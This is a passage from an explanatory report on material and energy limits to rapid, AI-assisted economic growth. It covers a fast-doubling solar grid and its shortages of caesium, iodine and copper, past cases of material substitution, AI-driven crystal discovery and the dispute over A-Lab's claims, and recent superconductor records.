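| Parts and factories, without delays | 20 | 13 days |
| Parts, factories and all delays | 16 | 16 days |

The factory figures are less certain than the physics behind the panels. Binder had Claude design the lightest plant for each process and estimate how long it would take to build. Claude estimated two or three weeks for most plants and up to five for the hottest, because their linings crack if they heat too quickly. Real smelters and mines take far longer to build, and nobody has tried to build one in three weeks with unlimited robot labour.

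Less favourable assumptions still give fast growth. With factories as heavy as today's and no delays, Binder finds a doubling time of 32 days. If the lighter plants each took six months to build, the same method would give about 33 days. Combining today's heavier factories with six-month construction gives a doubling time of roughly two months. The 16-day figure could easily be wrong, but energy alone probably wouldn't stop a well-designed solar economy from doubling every month or two.

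### Which elements would run short

Binder compares known mineral supplies with what the grid would need at several sizes. One petawatt, a million billion watts, is about 55 times the world's present power use of 18 terawatts. Panels for a grid that size would cover about a sixth of the Earth's land. A grid that started at 18 terawatts and doubled every 16 days would reach one petawatt in about three months.

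| Element | Needed for one petawatt (million tons) | Reserves (million tons) | Need as a multiple of reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 884 | 980 | 0.9 |
| Nickel | 259 | 140 | 1.9 |
| Tin | 12.4 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Iodine | 90.8 | 6.3 | 14 |
| Caesium | 3.1 | at most 0.19 | at least 16 |

Caesium, a metal used in the perovskite layers, is the scarcest of these. In *Cesium*, Tuck (2026) reports that its main ore is pollucite and that poor availability has already pushed many users towards substitutes. According to USGS (2026), the Bikita Mine in Zimbabwe ran out of pollucite reserves in 2018, and the Sinclair Mine in Australia finished extracting its economically recoverable ore in 2019. The grid would exhaust known caesium reserves before it reached 100 terawatts. Binder proposes redesigning the absorbing layers without caesium, which should be possible but would require testing a new material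 for efficiency and durability.

Iodine would run out at about the same grid size, but the sea holds roughly a thousand times the 91 million tons that a one-petawatt grid needs. Seawater contains only about 0.06 parts per million of iodine, so collecting that much would require processing around 1.5 million cubic kilometres of water, even if the plants recovered all the iodine in it. Extraction from seawater would remove the limit on total supply, but it would be hard to scale up as fast as a grid that doubles every two weeks. Once growth slowed, recovering iodine from worn-out panels would reduce the need for new supplies.

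Tin reserves would run out at about half a petawatt. Most of the tin is in thin layers that collect electrons inside the cell, so replacing it would also mean changing the cell. Nickel reserves would run out at a similar size, but Binder lists at least 350 million tons of nickel resources, enough for one petawatt. Nearly all the nickel is in the batteries, so a different battery design could avoid the shortage.

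Copper seems less limiting by comparison, and Binder expects it to become a constraint only after panels cover most of the land. But one petawatt would take about 90% of today's copper reserves, leaving little for motors, buildings and everything else. Supplying the copper fast enough would also be difficult, because the grid would need about 440 million tons during the last 16-day doubling, roughly 19 years of output at the current rate. Mining would have to expand as fast as the panels did. Binder finds that mining costs barely slow growth, but this does not show how quickly miners could find enough new ore bodies and clear the rock above them.

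### What nobody has demonstrated

The panels are the least proven part of the hardware. Laboratory cells with two perovskite layers have reached 28% efficiency, but nobody makes such panels at large scale, and Binder's would have to survive a year of sun, rain and wind behind a few micrometres of protective coating and some thin plastic. The panels account for only about a sixth of the energy needed to build the grid, so making every layer twice as thick would add less than two days to the energy payback time. The design could therefore tolerate a moisture problem that thicker film would solve, but it would fail if the perovskite decayed by itself within weeks.

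The batteries depend on a catalyst made from iron, nitrogen and carbon, which helps oxygen react during discharge. Researchers have run it for hundreds of hours, but the design needs it to last a year, or nearly 9,000 hours. Falling short of that would matter less, because switching to simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only from about 55% to 50%.

The design also assumes abundant robot labour. Binder estimates the energy needed for most of the installation work by assuming that a one-kilowatt robot takes as long as a human crew, for example 24 hours for each ton of transmission tower. At that rate, the robots would use a trivial amount of energy. Getting them to work reliably outdoors in enormous numbers is much harder than powering them. In August 2026, Binder said that current systems could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple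 grippers.

### Why other machinery may hold growth back first

Even a perfect grid would not make the whole economy double in weeks. In Binder's model of an economy with today's fuel mix, making energy free raises maximum growth only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, at which the economy would still take five and a half months to double. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then become the constraint. Each of these industries could copy itself quickly if it needed only its own products, but they all have to supply one another.

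The new grid would therefore relieve a bottleneck, but with today's machinery it could shorten the doubling time of a solar economy from about 17 months to five and a half at best. Doubling in weeks would require similar improvements in the machinery that makes everything else. Binder considers robots, vehicles and silicon chips the most likely obstacles, because they need long supply chains and advanced manufacturing. The grid's own power switches are far simpler than the processors that would run the robots, yet Binder's lightweight factory for them needs 151 days to process as much energy as went into building it, nearly ten times as long as the aluminium smelting cell.

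## Finding substitutes for scarce materials

Binder's solar grid could grow large only if someone redesigned its panels to work without caesium. People who expect superintelligence to overcome shortages are counting on many such replacements. The clearest precedent is in nitrogen fertiliser, where chemists ended a shortage that seemed to threaten the world's food supply.

### Nitrogen from the air

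Plants need fixed nitrogen, meaning nitrogen combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrates. Nitrogen gas makes up 78% of the air, but its atoms come in tightly bonded pairs that most plants can't split. Until 1914, Chilean saltpetre, a mineral dug from the desert, supplied about two-thirds of the world's nitrogen fertiliser.

In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned in his *Address of the President before the British Association* that wheat would run short within a generation. The Spectator reported that the world's bread-eaters, who had grown from about 370 million in 1870 to 516.5 million, would by his account face famine in about thirty years. Land suitable for wheat was limited, so farmers would have to grow more on each acre, and the saltpetre this required would not last. Crookes urged chemists to fix nitrogen from the air and thought cheap hydroelectric power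 would make this affordable.

The German chemist Fritz Haber found a better method, which combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure and heat:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

Caveman Chemistry, a history of chemical processes, dates Haber's laboratory synthesis of ammonia to 1909. By 1912 the engineer Carl Bosch had a pilot plant at the chemical company BASF making a ton a day. Haber's catalyst was osmium, one of the rarest metals on Earth, so BASF's chemists tested thousands of other mixtures until they found one based on iron. Germany had imported about half its nitrogen from Chile in 1913, so it badly needed the process when a British blockade soon cut off that supply.

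The world now produces ammonia containing roughly 150 million tons of nitrogen a year. According to an essay from Maryland Humanities, the Haber-Bosch process keeps nearly half of humanity alive.

The Haber-Bosch process ended farming's dependence on Chilean nitrate but made it dependent on a large supply of energy. Making a ton of ammonia from air and water takes at least 20 gigajoules, about three times the minimum for a ton of iron, and the best plants use around 28. Most of that energy comes from natural gas, which also supplies the hydrogen. *The Macroecology of Sustainability* therefore counts nitrogen fertiliser among the ways that modern farming relies on finite fuels. Solar electricity could supply the hydrogen instead, by splitting water, but the energy requirement would remain.

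Nitrogen was an unusually favourable case because the element was never scarce. Chemists only had to convert it from a useless form to a useful one. Phosphorus, another fertiliser, is a harder case. Ayres (2005) points out in *On the Practical Limits to Substitution* that every living thing needs phosphorus to handle energy in its cells, that nothing can replace it, and that only one kind of mineral supplies it in quantity. Ayres thinks the ore will probably last a couple of hundred years. After that, farmers would have to recover phosphorus that has become locked up in soil.

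### How many metals have substitutes

In their 1975 lecture *Age of substitutability*, published in *Science* the following February, H. E. Goeller and Alvin Weinberg of Oak Ridge National Laboratory argued that an industrial society could replace almost every scarce material with an abundant one. Their main example was mercury. They made exceptions for phosphorus, some trace elements that crops need, and fossil hydrocarbons. The economy they described would run mostly on iron, aluminium, magnesium, glass, cement, wood and plastic, and its living standards would depend on the price of energy.

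Geology gives this some support. Ayres notes that twelve elements, including iron, aluminium, magnesium and manganese, make up 99.23% of the continental crust. All the other metals come from the remaining 0.77%, so an economy that could manage without them would face little risk from mines running out.

Graedel, Harper and colleagues (2013), in *On the materials basis of modern society*, assessed how well available substitutes could replace 62 metals and metalloids. They identified the uses that made up at least 80% of each one's tonnage in 2008, then looked for the best available substitute in each use, drawing on published research and interviews with materials scientists and product designers. They rated each substitute as exemplary (12.5 points), good (37.5), adequate (62.5) or poor (87.5), so a higher score means a metal is harder to replace.

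Half of all tungsten, for example, goes into hard cutting tools, for which boron nitride is an adequate substitute. Another 32% goes into light filaments, electrodes, steels and turbine parts, where molybdenum or nickel alloys perform well. Weighting these ratings by tonnage gives tungsten a score of about 53.

For a dozen of the 62 metals, the substitutes for their major uses were inadequate or did not seem to exist. None of the 62 had exemplary substitutes for all its major uses. Even copper, which aluminium can replace in power cable, had no good substitute across its uses as a whole. Graedel and colleagues conclude that higher prices often don't lead to substitution, because engineers have no alternative that works well enough.

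Tso-Ping Ma, a microchip engineer quoted in Yale Scientific, was unworried by the study, saying that when a material becomes very rare, people in the field look for something "as good or better". Graedel and colleagues' own examples partly support this view. After a civil war in Zaire cut cobalt supplies in the 1970s, researchers at General Motors and elsewhere developed excellent cobalt-free magnets. General Electric later developed turbine alloys with little or no rhenium. Both were new materials, whereas the study mostly rated replacements that already existed. Its results are strong evidence that an economy could not quickly swap one metal for another today, but much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could invent.

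People can also be too quick to declare a material irreplaceable. Chemists had been making methane from carbon dioxide and hydrogen for about a century when Ayres wrote in 2005 that photosynthesis was the only known chemical process that turned carbon dioxide into hydrocarbons.

### Why dysprosium is hard to replace

The cobalt-free magnets of the 1980s, made of neodymium, iron and boron, are now the standard strong magnets in electric cars and wind turbines. The solution to a cobalt shortage therefore created a dependence on neodymium and dysprosium, which are both rare earths, a family of chemically similar metals. Manufacturers add dysprosium to magnets that have to work at high temperatures. Graedel and colleagues found that it was among the metals with the poorest substitutes.

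A good permanent magnet must be strong and stay magnetised when exposed to heat or an opposing magnetic field. Iron provides most of the strength. Its magnetic electrons lie near the outside of the atom and help bond it to neighbouring atoms. This bonding largely suppresses the electrons' orbital motion, so the crystal only weakly holds their magnetism in a particular direction.

The electrons that make dysprosium magnetic sit deep inside the atom, in the 4f shell. The surrounding shells shield them from bonding, so they keep their orbital motion, and together they form a cloud shaped like a flattened ball. Electric forces from the surrounding crystal hold this cloud in one orientation. In heavy atoms an electron's magnetism is strongly tied to its orbit, so reversing the magnetism means turning the whole cloud against those forces. At room temperature, pulling the magnetism fully away from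 its preferred direction takes a field of about 7 tesla in the neodymium compound and about 15 tesla in the dysprosium version.

Few elements have an electron cloud of the right shape. Gadolinium, two places before dysprosium in the periodic table, has a half-filled 4f shell, which makes a spherical cloud that the crystal can't hold in place. Erbium, two places after, has an elongated cloud that would make the magnetisation favour the wrong direction. Terbium works even better than dysprosium but is rarer. Graedel and colleagues observe that the best substitute for a rare earth is usually another rare earth, which has the same supply risk.

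Even advanced AI could not give iron the partly filled 4f electron shell that makes dysprosium useful in magnets. Engineers can still reduce the need for dysprosium by concentrating it at the surfaces of the tiny grains inside a magnet, where reversal of the magnetization tends to start. They can also design motors that make their magnetic field with electric current instead of permanent magnets, though these motors are usually somewhat heavier or less efficient. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* draws a similar distinction between replacing an element within a material and replacing the whole material in a device. Redesigning the device often leaves more room for invention.

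The most advanced attempt to make strong magnets without rare earths uses iron nitride, in which nitrogen atoms stretch the iron crystal. The American company Niron Magnetics is building a plant in Sartell, Minnesota, to make 1,500 tons of magnets a year. In October 2024 the company expected the plant to open in 2026, but Argus Media's *Niron secures $150mn loan for RE-free magnet plant* (2026) gives an opening date of early 2027. The company is also seeking a site for a larger plant that would make up to 10,000 tons a year, about 1–2% of the global market according to Niron Magnetics (2026). By that estimate, the Sartell plant would supply around 0.2%.

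Niron Magnetics lists cooling pumps, car motors, robots and consumer electronics among the uses for iron nitride magnets. Iron nitride can be very strongly magnetic, but its magnetism is much easier to reverse than that of neodymium magnets, and it breaks down at a few hundred degrees Celsius. It could replace rare earths in cooler devices, freeing them for other uses, but it is a less obvious replacement for dysprosium in the hottest motors.

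### How AI systems propose new crystals

BASF found its iron catalyst by testing thousands of mixtures in the laboratory. AI systems can now examine millions of possible crystals by calculation before anyone makes one. The best-known example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe. It works in a loop:

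1. A program creates candidates by swapping some of the elements in known crystals. Over the whole project it produced more than a billion.
2. A neural network estimates the energy of each candidate and discards those that look unstable.
3. A slower quantum-mechanical method, density functional theory, calculates the energies of the rest.
4. The new results go back into the network's training data for the next round.

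The share of the network's choices that were stable in the slower calculation rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% after six rounds.

Generative models generate crystal structures directly, without the swapping. Microsoft's MatterGen starts with a random arrangement of atoms and adjusts it step by step until it resembles a plausible crystal. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (Pires, Cavignac and colleagues, 2026) uses Matra-Genoa, which builds up a description of a crystal much as a language model builds up a sentence. A user can specify the elements, their proportions and the symmetry. Other programs then calculate whether the result is stable.

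"Stable" here means that a crystal has lower energy than any mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition. Suppose elements A and B form a compound AB whose energy is 100 milli-electronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed new compound, A₃B, could instead form a mixture of pure A and AB, with half the atoms in each, at an average of 50 meV per atom below the pure elements. If A₃B lies 60 meV below, it is stable by 10 meV per atom. If it lies only 40 meV below, it could release energy by separating into A and AB. The lowest energies available across all compositions form a boundary called the convex hull, and stable compounds are those on it.

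GNoME found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with previously known crystals, but only 381,000 remained stable once the new structures were compared with one another. The search also displaced at least 5,000 structures that databases had listed as stable, and a future search could displace some of GNoME's in the same way.

The energies are uncertain too. Pires and colleagues give typical errors of tens of meV per atom, about as large as the margin by which most compounds are stable. The calculation also assumes a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly ordered crystal, whereas furnaces favour disorder. When two elements share half of a crystal's sites at random, in equal amounts, the disorder lowers the free energy by

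½ kT ln 2 per atom

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At 1,000 kelvin, or about 730 °C, that comes to 30 meV per atom. If the ordered arrangement has an advantage of only 10 meV, the furnace will probably produce the disordered one.

Screening for stability also excludes some valuable materials. A search limited to materials on the convex hull would reject diamond, which is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure but lasts indefinitely because its atoms cannot easily rearrange.

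### A-Lab and the dispute over its discoveries

A predicted crystal must be made before it can replace a scarce material, so researchers in Berkeley built a robotic laboratory, A-Lab, to make some of the predicted crystals. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how its robots mix powders, heat them in one of four furnaces, grind the product and measure it by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays indicates how the atoms are arranged. Language models trained on published recipes generate up to five recipes for each target material. If none yields a product that is more than half target material, another program identifies which reactions took place and selects new ingredients.

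Early recipes for the iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉ stalled at intermediate compounds that would release only 8 meV of energy per atom in forming the target. A-Lab found a route through a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The original A-Lab report listed 41 new compounds from 58 targets after 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues re-examined the data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted crystals. A-Lab's software had fitted ordered structures to X-ray patterns that known materials would fit just as well.

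Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later revised the A-Lab team's claims in *Author Correction*. They confirm 36 successes, call four inconclusive and remove one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data. They also say that "new" meant new to their prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The corrected result, 36 of 57 targets, counts partly disordered products as successes. It is good evidence that a robot can work out how to make a requested powder, but not that the robot found materials nobody had. It often took several failed attempts to make a powder, since only 30% of the robot's 353 recipes worked.

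GNoME's much larger collection has drawn criticism as well. According to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of laboratory automation, the chemists Cheetham and Seshadri found little evidence that its crystals were novel, credible and useful all at once. Merchant and colleagues' best evidence that the crystals are credible is that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures.

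### Results from 2025 and 2026

In a stricter test, published in November 2026 as *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues used an electric arc to melt together the ingredients of 34 compounds that large databases list as stable or nearly stable. Only eight formed in a predicted structure. Of those, three had already been reported, three were entirely new, and two were partly new. Most of the failures produced disordered crystals or separated into several compounds.

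Of the 31 compounds that appeared in more than one database, 14 were listed as stable in one and unstable in another.

Di Gianluca and colleagues found that simple checks would have removed most of the failures. The checks kept only compounds that had a low predicted chance of disorder, that one database placed below the hull, and whose atoms would return to their places after a small push. Eleven of the 34 compounds passed, and eight of those formed, while none of the other 23 did. The checks need no new quantum-mechanical calculations, so better selection alone might raise the success rate from 24% to 73%. However, the researchers chose these criteria after seeing the results, so the rate could well be lower on new compounds.

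Success in making predicted compounds varies widely with the kind of chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds within one well-understood family, while Narayan and colleagues made none of 15 sulfides and selenides. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports success with 44% of the candidates its model selected, though many turned out to be already known. An earlier model that used only chemical formulas produced nine candidates, none of which formed.

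A-Lab works in open air, which rules out many battery materials. A newer autonomous laboratory, described in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), handles air-sensitive powders and uses language models to plan its search for lithium conductors. In *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues (2026) had AI agents grow thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a standard battery material. The agents stated hypotheses and deliberately tested conditions that they predicted would fail. After 18 experiments, they had found that good films form only between 650 and 690 °C. Manufacturers would need the same kind of information about a new material.

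Pires and colleagues gave a general-purpose AI agent access to their database, Alexandria, and asked it for an untried solar-cell material made from abundant, non-toxic elements. The agent first chose SrSnS₂, a compound of strontium, tin and sulfur. It then found that the best reaction for making the compound would release only 6 meV per atom, so the strontium and tin atoms would probably mix at random in the furnace. It chose Sr₂ZnP₂, made of strontium, zinc and phosphorus, instead. The search took four minutes and 20 seconds. Later calculations supported the agent's estimate of how Sr₂ZnP₂ absorbs light. But the one group known to have made the material, in 2011, found half of its zinc sites empty, and nobody has built a solar cell from it.

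### From a predicted crystal to a factory

The numbers fall steeply between the first calculation and a useful product.

| Stage | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate structures in Alexandria | more than 400 million | Pires and colleagues |
| Compounds in Alexandria that calculations show as stable | 193,416 | Pires and colleagues |
| Formed when tried by arc melting | 8 of 34 | Di Gianluca and colleagues |
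| Formed and entirely new | 3 of 34 | Di Gianluca and colleagues |
| Promising lithium conductors among GNoME's crystals, by calculation | 528 | Merchant and colleagues |

Even a low success rate would yield many new materials. If three in 34 of GNoME's 381,000 crystals were new and possible to make, there would be more than 30,000 of them. This estimate is rough, because the 34 were all compounds suited to arc melting. A-Lab attempted 57 targets in 17 days. At that pace, about 310 such laboratories could attempt all 381,000 crystals in a year. An automated economy could easily afford that many laboratories, though many of the crystals would need different equipment.

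Finding out which materials are useful is slower. A battery electrolyte must conduct lithium, avoid reacting with the electrodes, and survive thousands of charges. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* describes a robotic search for better-conducting electrolytes, which still had to be tested in complete battery cells. AI can shorten some of these tests. Attia and colleagues predicted a battery's lifetime from its first few charging cycles, which let them screen 224 fast-charging methods in 16 days, though they still ran further tests to check the predictions. A superintelligence might predict wear far more accurately, but someone would have to run at least a few devices long enough to check its predictions.

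Manufacturing then requires a process that works at scale. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* reports that Rainbow, an autonomous laboratory, ran 3,648 syntheses to tune light-emitting nanocrystals to six target colours and then enlarged the batches 30-fold. A-Lab makes a few grams at a time, whereas Niron's plant will have to make about four tons of magnets a day. Discovery was a small part of the work on iron nitride, whose magnetic form chemists identified in 1951. Fastmarkets' *Niron Magnetics gets $25 million to develop rare earth-free magnet* dates the company's founding to 2014 and gives its production target for the end of 2024 as 1,000 kilograms a year.

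A successful new material also relieves a shortage only if its ingredients are more plentiful than those it replaces. Di Gianluca and colleagues' three new compounds are all mostly platinum by weight. *A self-reliance framework for identifying strategic advanced materials* suggests that platinum diselenide could replace indium oxide in some transistors, which would exchange one scarce metal for another. Researchers can avoid this by asking for abundant elements from the start of an AI search, as Pires and colleagues did. *Discovery of Sustainable Energy Materials Via the Machine‐Learned Material Space* maps materials by their optical properties, so researchers can start from a material that contains a rare or toxic element and look nearby for a similar one without it.

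## Room-temperature superconductors

A superconductor carries electric current with no resistance. The Dutch physicist Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered the effect in 1911, in mercury at 4.2 kelvin (K), or about −269 °C. Every superconductor loses this property above its critical temperature, and at ordinary pressure all known superconductors must be kept very cold. One that worked at room temperature, about 295 K, would allow power lines that lose no energy to resistance and strong magnets that need no refrigeration.

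A room-temperature superconductor would carry current without resistance or cooling, which no existing wire can do, whereas most substitute materials only do an existing job with different elements. No known law of physics rules it out. It would add only a few percent to the electricity supply, but would probably do more to relieve shortages of copper and rare earths.

### How electrons pair up

In an ordinary metal, electrons collide with flaws and vibrating atoms and lose some of their energy as heat. In a superconductor, electrons form pairs that all move together in one quantum state, so a collision can't slow a single electron without supplying the energy to break it out of that state. A superconductor also pushes magnetic fields out of its interior, which is called the Meissner effect (Naru News, *What is superconductivity?*). Physicists like to see both zero resistance and the Meissner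 effect before they accept a claim of superconductivity, because a loose contact or a change in crystal structure can also make resistance drop suddenly.

In conventional superconductors, vibrations of the crystal bind the pairs. A passing electron pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it. The atoms are heavy and spring back slowly, so for a moment they leave a patch of positive charge that attracts a second electron. The physicist William McMillan published a formula for the resulting critical temperature in 1968. Gao, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025), in *The Maximum Tc of Conventional Superconductors at Ambient Pressure*, use it in this form:

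T_c = (ω / 1.2) × exp[ −1.04 (1 + λ) / (λ − μ (1 + 0.62 λ)) ]

Here ω is an average vibration frequency, expressed as a temperature, λ is the strength of the coupling between electrons and vibrations, and μ, usually about 0.1, represents the electrons' repulsion. With ω at 1,800 K and λ at 2, the formula gives a critical temperature of about 260 K, though it is only approximate when λ exceeds about 1.5. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces the critical temperature to 22 K, and lowering ω to 400 K while keeping λ at 2 reduces it to 58 K. A high critical temperature therefore requires both strong coupling and fast vibrations, which come from light atoms and stiff bonds.

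Cuprates, the copper-oxide ceramics that superconduct at the highest temperatures known at ordinary pressure, don't fit this account. Physicists call them unconventional and still don't agree on how their electrons pair.

### From a ceramic to a wire

A high critical temperature isn't enough to make a material useful. The material must also superconduct at ordinary pressure, because the diamond presses used in laboratories can't pressurize a whole power line. It must carry a large current in a strong magnetic field, because either can destroy superconductivity. Manufacturers must also be able to make it into kilometres of flexible wire.

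The largest current a superconductor can carry falls to zero at its critical temperature, so engineers run it well below that point. Yttrium barium copper oxide (YBCO) has a critical temperature of 93 K. Engineers cool YBCO power cables to about 77 K, the boiling point of nitrogen, and magnets made of similar materials for fusion reactors to about 20 K. If a new material needed the same proportional margin as YBCO cables, a cable working at 300 K would require a critical temperature of about 360 K. Uncooled wiring made from a material with a critical temperature of 298 K would stop superconducting on days warmer than 25°C.

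The cuprates show how long the remaining steps can take. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, discovered the first one in 1986, and other researchers found YBCO within months. Many people expected superconducting power lines to follow soon, because nitrogen is a cheap coolant.

But cuprates are brittle, and current passes poorly between their crystal grains unless the grains line up to within a few degrees. Manufacturers first packed a bismuth cuprate into silver tubes and rolled them flat, which aligned the plate-shaped grains but used a lot of silver. Later they coated a metal strip with thin layers whose crystals all point the same way and grew a film of YBCO, a micrometre or two thick, on top. Companies began to sell this tape in useful lengths in the mid-2000s, almost twenty years after the discovery. Engineers needed that time to learn how to align grains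 over hundreds of metres, not to find a better superconductor. The tape is still expensive, and ordinary cables still dominate the grid.

### The record at ordinary pressure

The table gives some of the main steps since 1911. One gigapascal (GPa) is about 10,000 times the pressure of the atmosphere.

| Year | Material | Critical temperature | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | ordinary |
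| 1974 | Niobium-germanium film | 23 K | ordinary |
| 1987 | YBCO | 93 K | ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury cuprate | 133 K | ordinary |
| 2001 | Magnesium diboride (conventional) | 39 K | ordinary |
| 2015 | Hydrogen sulfide | 203 K | about 150 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 250–260 K | about 170–190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum-scandium hydride | up to 298 K | about 260 GPa |
| 2026 | Mercury cuprate after pressure quenching | 151 K | ordinary |

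The 1993 record stood for more than thirty years. In March 2026 a group at the University of Houston raised it by 18 K without changing the compound. The same mercury cuprate can reach 164 K under a pressure of 31 GPa, and the group found a way to keep part of that improvement after removing the pressure. Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench*, describe the procedure:

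1. They squeezed a crystal between two diamonds, at 10 to 30 GPa, until its critical temperature rose above 150 K.
2. They cooled it to 4.2 K with the pressure still on.
3. They released the pressure quickly.
4. They warmed the crystal and measured its resistance.

The best sample's critical temperature fell from 158 K at 18.9 GPa to 151 K at ordinary pressure. The pressure has to be released at a low temperature because cold atoms have little energy to return to their usual arrangement. When the group released it at 77 K instead of a lower temperature, the crystal had a critical temperature of only 139 K. X-ray measurements showed the original crystal structure, but with blurred lines, which suggests that strain and small defects hold the improved state in place. Irving (2026), in *Physicists Just Achieved Superconductivity at Highest Temperature Yet*, compares this to diamond, which also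 keeps a structure formed under pressure.

The improved cuprate is much less durable than diamond. It lasted at least three days at 77 K, but its critical temperature declined after heating above 200 K. In one sample, warming to room temperature lowered it from 147 K to 143 K. So even if quenching produced a much higher critical temperature, a room-temperature wire would need defects that heat could not remove.

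The 151 K figure is the temperature at which resistance begins to drop steeply. Conover (2026), in *When the pressure's off, this superconductor appears to break records*, notes that the experiment did not confirm zero resistance, the definitive test, but considers the result credible because physicists already know the compound well. A magnetic measurement adds some support. The group removed one sample from the diamonds and found that about 78% of it was superconducting, with a critical temperature near 140 K, still above the old record. Another sample showed a possible transition at 172 K, but the group could not reproduce it.

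Scale is another problem. Dumé (2026) reports in *Pressure quench increases superconducting transition temperature* that the samples were just 50 to 80 micrometres across, about the width of a hair. Making a cable would require a way to quench kilometres of material, or to grow a film with the same strain and defects without the diamonds.

### Hydrides under enormous pressure

Hydrides, compounds in which cages of hydrogen surround metal atoms, have the highest critical temperatures. Hydrogen is the lightest element, so it vibrates fastest, and high pressure makes its electrons behave like those in a metal. Hydrides are conventional superconductors, so calculations can guide the search for them.

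The strongest example is a hydride of lanthanum and scandium, which *Predicted hot superconductivity in LaSc2H24 under pressure* proposed in June 2024 from calculations alone. Sixteen months later, Song, Ma and colleagues reported making it in *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (2025). They squeezed a lanthanum-scandium alloy with a hydrogen-rich powder to about 260 GPa, comparable to the pressure in the Earth's outer core, and heated the mixture with a laser. Resistance began to fall at temperatures as high as 298 K, close to the calculated critical temperature of 296 K, and reached zero in two of the pressure cells.

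A magnetic field of 9 tesla lowered the transition temperature by 11 K, as it should in a superconductor, and X-ray measurements matched the predicted arrangement of metal atoms. Song and colleagues could not test whether the samples expelled magnetic fields because the samples were too small. The earlier prediction makes the result more believable than a surprise discovery, but other laboratories still need to repeat it. As of late November 2026, Naru News did not consider any room-temperature superconductor confirmed.

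Later work has strengthened the evidence for superconductivity in hydrides generally. *Synthesis and stability of high-Tc LaH10±δ films at high pressures* (August 2026) reports a critical temperature of 247 K at 176 GPa in lanthanum hydride made from thin films. DPG (2026), a conference abstract from the German Physical Society, describes tests of hydrides that detect trapped magnetic fields and measure the energy needed to break electron pairs. These tests do not depend on measuring resistance.

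Lowering the pressure has been much harder. The lanthanum-scandium compound starts to break down below about 194 GPa. According to AZoM's *Scientists Reveal Structural Secrets of Superconductors at Near Room Temperatures*, adding yttrium to lanthanum hydride allowed superconductivity near −12 °C at about 1.4 million atmospheres, down from 1.88 million. *Superconducting Hydride Mg2RhH6 Experimentally Achieved at Lower Pressure* (2026) reports a magnesium-rhodium hydride that superconducts at 30 GPa, but its critical temperature is only 24 K at that pressure, and 29 K when made at 53 GPa. Even 30 GPa is far more than a cable could withstand, so a useful hydride would have to survive once the pressure is removed.

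### Claims that failed

In 2023 Lee, Kim and Kwon, researchers in South Korea, announced that a material they called LK-99 superconducted at room temperature and ordinary pressure. They had made it from lead, copper, phosphorus, sulfur and oxygen. *Glassy magnetic freezing of interacting clusters in LK-99-family materials* (2026) recounts that within two months many laboratories had tried and failed to reproduce the result, and that the published recipe was not a balanced chemical reaction. The sharp drop in resistance reported for LK-99 came from copper sulfide, an impurity that changes its crystal structure at around 100 °C.

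Claims about hydrides have failed too. *Nature* retracted a 2020 report of room-temperature superconductivity in a compound of carbon, sulfur and hydrogen, as noted in the references of *Direct Validation of Superconductivity through Contact-Free Detection of Persistent Supercurrents* (2026). New claims continue to appear. *Wrinkles and Magnetic Flux Trapping in Graphite Nanoflakes* (2026) reports that graphite powder heated in air traps magnetic fields at temperatures up to at least 390 K, and suggests that wrinkles in the flakes may superconduct. Trapped magnetism alone is weak evidence of superconductivity, since tiny amounts of an ordinary magnetic impurity can also keep a powder magnetised.

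### How high the critical temperature could go

In the 1960s and 1970s, many physicists expected that no conventional superconductor would work above 30–40 K. Based on the materials they knew, they thought anything higher would need unrealistically strong coupling. Cuprates later superconducted far above 40 K, but by a different mechanism. Hydrides then showed that conventional superconductors could exceed this limit too, although only under high pressure. At ordinary pressure, the conventional record is still 39 K, held by magnesium diboride.

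A much higher limit comes from Trachenko, Monserrat and colleagues (2024), in *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature*, who start from the constants of nature. The speed of an atom's vibrations depends on the strength of its bonds and on its mass. For the bonds they use the energy that holds an electron in a hydrogen atom, which corresponds to a temperature of about 158,000 K. For the mass they use a hydrogen nucleus, which is 1,836 times as heavy as an electron. The fastest vibration is then roughly

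ω_max ≈ 158,000 K × √(1/1,836) ≈ 3,680 K

The critical temperature can reach perhaps a tenth to a fifth of this, or 370 to 740 K, because stronger coupling makes the crystal unstable. Since their method gives only the order of magnitude, Trachenko and colleagues state the bound as 100 to 1,000 K, a range that includes room temperature (about 300 K).

Gao and colleagues thought that estimate was too high for real materials. They had calculated the vibrations and coupling of more than 20,000 metals, many of them hypothetical. A few had individual vibrations with frequencies as high as 5,400 K, but these belonged to hydrogen molecules trapped in the crystal and hardly affected the electrons. The average frequency in McMillan's formula rarely exceeded 1,800 K.

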